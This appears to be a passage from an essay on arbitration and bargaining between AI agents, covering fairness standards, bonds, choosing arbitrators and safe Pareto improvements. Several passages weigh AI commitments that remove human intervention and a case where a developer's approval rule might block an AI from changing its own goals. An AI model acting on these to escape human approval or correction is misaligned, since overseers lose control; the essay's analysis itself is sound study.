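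*A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes a partial defence for an agent that cannot yet commit to the procedure it wants, perhaps because no trustworthy arbitrator exists. The agent can block itself from learning about the other's commitments, so that the other gains nothing by rushing to commit. This is risky because the other side may do the same.

An agent will also refuse arbitration if it can do better without it. Suppose B has another offer of 60 units, which it would have to give up to make this deal. It expects only 56.25 from the arbitrator, so it walks away and A gets nothing. An arbitrator who knew about the offer could prevent this by counting only what B receives above 60 as its gain, which leaves 40 units to divide. The Nash solution gives A 20 of them. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does too, because A's limit of 60 units doesn't matter when only 40 are available, so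 the agents have no disagreement left to arbitrate.

But B would claim to have such an offer whether or not it did, so it needs a way to prove it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose agents deal with one another, recommends tools that let an agent certify a claim such as "sufficient funds" without revealing its balance. Proving a claim can sometimes expose information that an opponent could exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example of two countries close to war over territory. One has a strong army and could get a better settlement by showing it to inspectors, but they would also discover its weak point, so it keeps them out and the countries fight. The paper's remedy is a program that discloses information only to an opponent whose program has committed to the agreed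 settlement. Current systems cannot make commitments of this kind.

Waiting can also destroy an agreement. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a race in which the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive lead. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each country values every tenfold increase equally, the race is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units, so each would prefer an even split, which guarantees it 5,000. But a country that thinks its chance of winning is above roughly 92 percent prefers to race.

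The same reasoning applies to the two agents, though the threshold depends on their attitude to risk. If B could try to seize all 100 units and cared only about its average payoff, it would refuse arbitration once it thought its chance of success was above 56 percent. Both agents therefore need to agree to arbitration while neither is confident of winning some other way.

### Enforcing the award

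If B loses, it will have 50 units instead of the 62.5 it considers fair, so it needs a reason not to take the other 12.5 if it can. One solution is for each agent to deposit a bond that it forfeits if it disobeys the ruling. B's bond must be worth more than 12.5 units to B. A bond protects an award only if someone neutral holds it. American insurers have left some medical arbitration awards unpaid, which shows what can happen when the loser keeps control of the money.

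*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) makes the most direct proposal for enforcing rulings between agents, in a setting where agents hire other agents. The hired agent deposits a stake before it starts work. The client can challenge the result within a fixed period by posting a matching bond. If an automatic check cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents rules on it. A smart contract, a program that holds the money and follows preset rules, then releases or confiscates the stake. The matching bond discourages frivolous challenges, unlike the low fees for medical arbitration.

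Escrow suits the compute example because a data centre could hold the 100 units and divide them according to the award. But Forethought points out that escrow cannot hold future wealth, and that courts in most common-law countries will not generally enforce a promise to hand over income from a contract that nobody has signed. Private arbitration might not be able to enforce such a promise without the courts' power of coercion.

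Major powers have no court above them, and Forethought considers several substitutes:

- Both sides grow in step, so that neither can gain a decisive advantage from one betrayal and each can punish small ones. Secret advances would undermine this.
- Each side installs AI systems that enforce the terms against its own interests. The other side then has to verify what those systems will do.
- The two sides jointly build an enforcer strong enough to deter both. Historically, anyone could see that such a force would be the first thing worth capturing. Forethought thinks that a jointly designed AI could in principle be resistant to tampering and easy to verify.

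The joint enforcer is the closest to arbitration and also the most demanding. An AI that is hard to tamper with could still apply a standard that one side had secretly built into its design. Forethought is unsure whether such a deal is possible, though more hopeful than not.

Agents that can verify each other's programs might not need a separate enforcer. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with conditional disclosure, each program can carry out an agreed outcome and punish any program that deviates. This can sustain every feasible outcome that gives each side at least as much as it would get under the harshest punishment the others could impose. In the compute example, both the 50–50 and the 37.5–62.5 division qualify, so the theorem leaves the choice between standards open. An arbitrator could make that choice and leave enforcement to the programs.

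Binding awards also conflict with some ordinary safeguards. *Risks and Controls* recommends that a person approve any irreversible or high-value transaction, and that high-value agreements have a cancellation period. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that some commitments may be credible only if a human cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate such decisions to AI agents. If A's owner could reject the award, the owner would keep it only when A had won, and B would have no reason to take part. The owner could instead approve the arbitration agreement before the hearing and give up the right to reject the result. A person would then still make the important choice, but may not foresee how an unfamiliar arbitrator will rule.

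Forethought also suggests that parties could agree to cancel a deal if a specified future AI model judged that they had made it unwisely. This would protect an agent that had submitted too hastily, but whoever lost the arbitration would always want to invoke it.

### An arbitrator that ignores the claims

Under the conventional rule, an arbitrator who gives any weight to the offers rewards the agent with the more extreme standard. Suppose the arbitrator thinks 43.75 appropriate and gives the midpoint of the two offers a weight of 0.3. With offers of 50 and 37.5, A gets 43.75. If A switched to the convenient standard that gives it all 60 units it can use, the award would rise to 45.25. B could reply that computing power should go to whoever can use the most of it, which would leave A nothing, and the award would fall to about 39.6. B ends up ahead because A can never use more than 60 units,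 so B has more room to exaggerate.

Under the final-offer rule, the same move hurts A. If the arbitrator's view has a standard deviation of 5 units and B stays at 37.5, asking for 60 cuts A's chance of winning from 50 to 16 percent and its average award from 43.75 to 41.1 units.

This works only if the arbitrator's view is independent. An arbitrator can learn from offers about facts that only the parties know, as in Gibbons's model. A's demand for 50 may reveal something about how A uses computing power, but it does not show that the Nash solution is correct. An arbitrator who treated both standards as legitimate because sincere agents held them would encourage agents to sincerely adopt extreme standards.

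Precedents create a slower version of the problem. *Governance by Design* (2026), a plan for institutions among agents on the internet, recommends a registry of past rulings to keep interpretation consistent. A registry would make arbitrators more predictable, which draws the offers together. But if each Nash award makes the next one more likely, A has a reason to spend far more on a case than 12.5 units are worth, and to bring easy cases first. Whoever published the most could similarly influence an arbitrator trained on published arguments.

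### An arbitrator with one of two standards

Under the normal distribution, the arbitrator is most likely to favour a share near 43.75. A machine arbitrator might instead apply one of the two standards exactly, with an equal chance of each. The gap formula then fails, as it did for the pay dispute with two likely standards.

The agents' own standards are not stable offers. Against B's 37.5, A can ask for 60 at no risk. An arbitrator who thinks 50 is correct still finds 60 closer, since it is 10 units away and 37.5 is 12.5 away. A then gets 48.75 on average. B can reply by offering A 16, which an arbitrator who favours 37.5 still finds closer than 60, and A's average falls to 38. But then A can ask for 58 and win under either standard. B has to move back towards the middle to win under either one, and the cycle starts again.

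*Discrete final-offer arbitration model* (Mazalov and Zabelin, 2002) solves this kind of game for wage disputes in which offers must lie within a fixed range and the arbitrator has two possible views, symmetric about the middle of that range. If the two views are equally likely and at least half the range apart, both sides make the most extreme offers allowed. If the views are closer together, each side has to choose its offer at random.

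In the compute example, their method has A ask for all 60 units about 41 percent of the time and otherwise for between 43 and 60. B leaves A between 16 and 32 units about 93 percent of the time, and otherwise 40 or 41. On average, A asks for 54 units and B would leave it 28. These averages are more than twice as far apart as the standards the agents claim to believe in. A still receives about 43 units on average, so the exaggeration gains neither side much. But because of it, an observer can learn very little from the offers about what either agent thinks is fair, and the award is sometimes far from both standards.

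### The race to choose the arbitrator

If the arbitrator is a program, both agents may be able to run it before the hearing, which human arbitration seldom allows. If the program will return 50, both agents name 50, as in Crawford's result for a known arbitrator, and the hearing is pointless. The choice of program then determines the outcome, so A will propose an arbitrator that applies the Nash solution, B will propose one that applies Kalai-Smorodinsky, and they will have the same disagreement as before.

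Adding random noise to the arbitrator's answer does not make the agents indifferent between arbitrators, because their average shares still follow the arbitrator's average view. If that view is normally distributed with a mean of 46, A gets an average of 46 whatever the standard deviation. A therefore always prefers the arbitrator with the higher mean. The agents will be indifferent only if they can't tell which way each arbitrator leans.

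Forethought's example of this is a wager about a moral question, which two people want an AI to settle. They agree on a developer they both roughly trust, a test of the model's fairness, the exact wording of the question and a date, which may be so far ahead that the model does not exist yet. Forethought accepts that people must negotiate the choice of model and prompt, but expects them to manage this while the answer is still unknown. That is a reasonable hope when neither side can yet answer the question, but less so in the compute dispute, where each agent could try out today's models and see which wording favoured its standard. Han and colleagues found that models applied different standards to their own shares depending on how a question was worded.

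Labour arbitration has other ways to choose an arbitrator, with different weaknesses. New Jersey has used both mutual vetoes and random selection, and the agents could apply either to a list of arbitrators.

Suppose the list has seven arbitrators, four who apply the Nash solution and three who apply Kalai-Smorodinsky. If each agent strikes out three, A removes the Kalai-Smorodinsky arbitrators, B removes three of the Nash arbitrators, and the one left gives A 50 units. If one of the four Nash arbitrators were replaced with a Kalai-Smorodinsky arbitrator, A would get 37.5. Vetoes work well when arbitrators' views are spread evenly, because they leave someone near the middle. They work badly when there are two camps, because replacing one name on the list can decide the dispute. A random draw from the seven gives A an average of 44.6 units, and replacing one name lowers that by less than 2.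 DiGiovanni and Clifton note that players don't need a third party to supply a random signal, since they can all use the same natural source.

Anyone who can add names to the list can skew a random draw. On a list of ten, split evenly, a draw gives A an average of 43.75. Adding ten more copies of a Nash arbitrator would raise that to 46.9. Programs are easy to copy, so whoever vets the list would have to recognise copies and closely related models under different names. *Risks and Controls* raises a similar problem with reputations, which depend on agents not being able to return under a new identity.

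### Rules from developers, platforms and the law

The regress stops if someone other than the two agents chooses the arbitrator. Legislatures did this for disputes over police contracts and medical bills. For AI agents, the choice might fall to developers, who could write norms of impartial bargaining into their models' published instructions, or to the platforms where agents meet. Several proposals from 2026 leave the choice to platforms or to the agents' contracts.

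- *Risks and Controls* recommends that contracts or platform terms name arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods for high-value agreements. It adds that this would work "only at human speed".
- *Governance by Design* calls for automated arbitration with an appeals process and a panel of people for the hardest cases. It suggests that jurors put up money that they can lose.
- *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) works through an example in which a compliance agent blocks an order because of old press coverage. A human panel examines a record of the agent's reasoning, finds the rule too strict and files its ruling for later panels to use.
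- *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, quotes a post in which an agent presents its own "legal system" for agents. Payments would sit in escrow, and neutral arbitrators who had put up collateral would divide disputed money in proportion.

Most of these proposals concern whether somebody kept an agreement or did the work, as in grievance arbitration, so they are easier to put into practice than a ruling between two standards of fairness. The quoted post does describe a division of disputed money, but under the conventional rule, which rewards exaggeration.

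An imposed rule works only if the agents keep using the platform that imposes it. A platform can refuse service to agents that have made commitments incompatible with arbitration, but agents with enough at stake could bargain elsewhere. Agents also have a reason to influence the people who choose the platform's arbitrator. A platform that earned most of its fees from agents like B might choose the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution because it favours them. But a rule chosen for thousands of unknown disputes is harder to slant towards one agent than a rule chosen for a single case, because the same agent may be in A's position in one dispute and B's in another.

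### Making failure cheaper

The agents could also keep their standards and reduce the damage when those standards clash. One way is a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. Unlike arbitration, it doesn't require the agents to agree on a fair division or on someone to choose one. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes plans for work on this idea at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs.

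In one example, two agents negotiate over the values of an AI that will succeed them. One demands a half share. The other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each keeps its demand but adds a clause under which they will compete for control without the device if their demands clash and the other agent has the same clause. Both avoid the worst outcome without conceding anything.

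A *surrogate goal* instead gives B something worthless to threaten. Suppose B threatens to delete A's data unless A accepts 37.5 units. A could build a successor that minds the deletion of a worthless dummy file as much as the deletion of the data, or very slightly more. If the successor is as likely to give in to one threat as to the other, and deleting the dummy file is no worse for B than deleting the data, B might as well threaten the dummy file. If the talks then fail and B carries out the threat, A loses only that file.

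Agents could also simulate a war and honour its result instead of fighting. This resembles arbitration, but the award reflects who is stronger, regardless of what is fair.

The agreement to make failure less harmful gives each side less reason to moderate its demands, which is how critics explained the chilling effect of arbitration. An agent may therefore refuse to join unless it knows that joining will not lead the other to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying two versions of this condition. In one, an agent's demand must be the same as if the other had not joined. In the other, it must be the same as if the agent had known beforehand that the other would not join. An agent that demands 60 percent whether or not the other joins, but would have demanded 50 had it known beforehand that the other would not, meets the first condition and fails the second.

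Arbitration in the compute example would fail both. Without an arbitrator, if B learned of A's firm commitment to 50 before making its own, it would take the remaining 50, because otherwise it would get nothing. With an arbitrator, B can refuse and expect 56.25. The scheme in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* avoids this by never promising an agent more than it would get by conceding everything, which is why its guarantee in the compute example is so small. Arbitration promises both agents much more, and relies on the risk of losing to restrain their demands. If the hearing uses few resources and both agents obey the award, they would lose very little when a refusal leads to arbitration.

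Safe Pareto improvements also lead to a regress, because agents may prefer different improvements and then have to bargain over which one to adopt. DiGiovanni and colleagues' 2024 work gives conditions under which each agent has its own reason to adopt the same one. The agents must, among other things, be able to verify how the other's program would have behaved in other circumstances, and hold optimistic beliefs about how agents that refuse to join will bargain. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats these assumptions as open questions.

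Both methods also work only if agents have not already ruled them out. The center gives the example of a developer that forbids its AI to change the AI's values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misaligned AI, but it could prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal if a war made it impossible to ask anyone. The center plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. It has found informally that they are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given extensive background.
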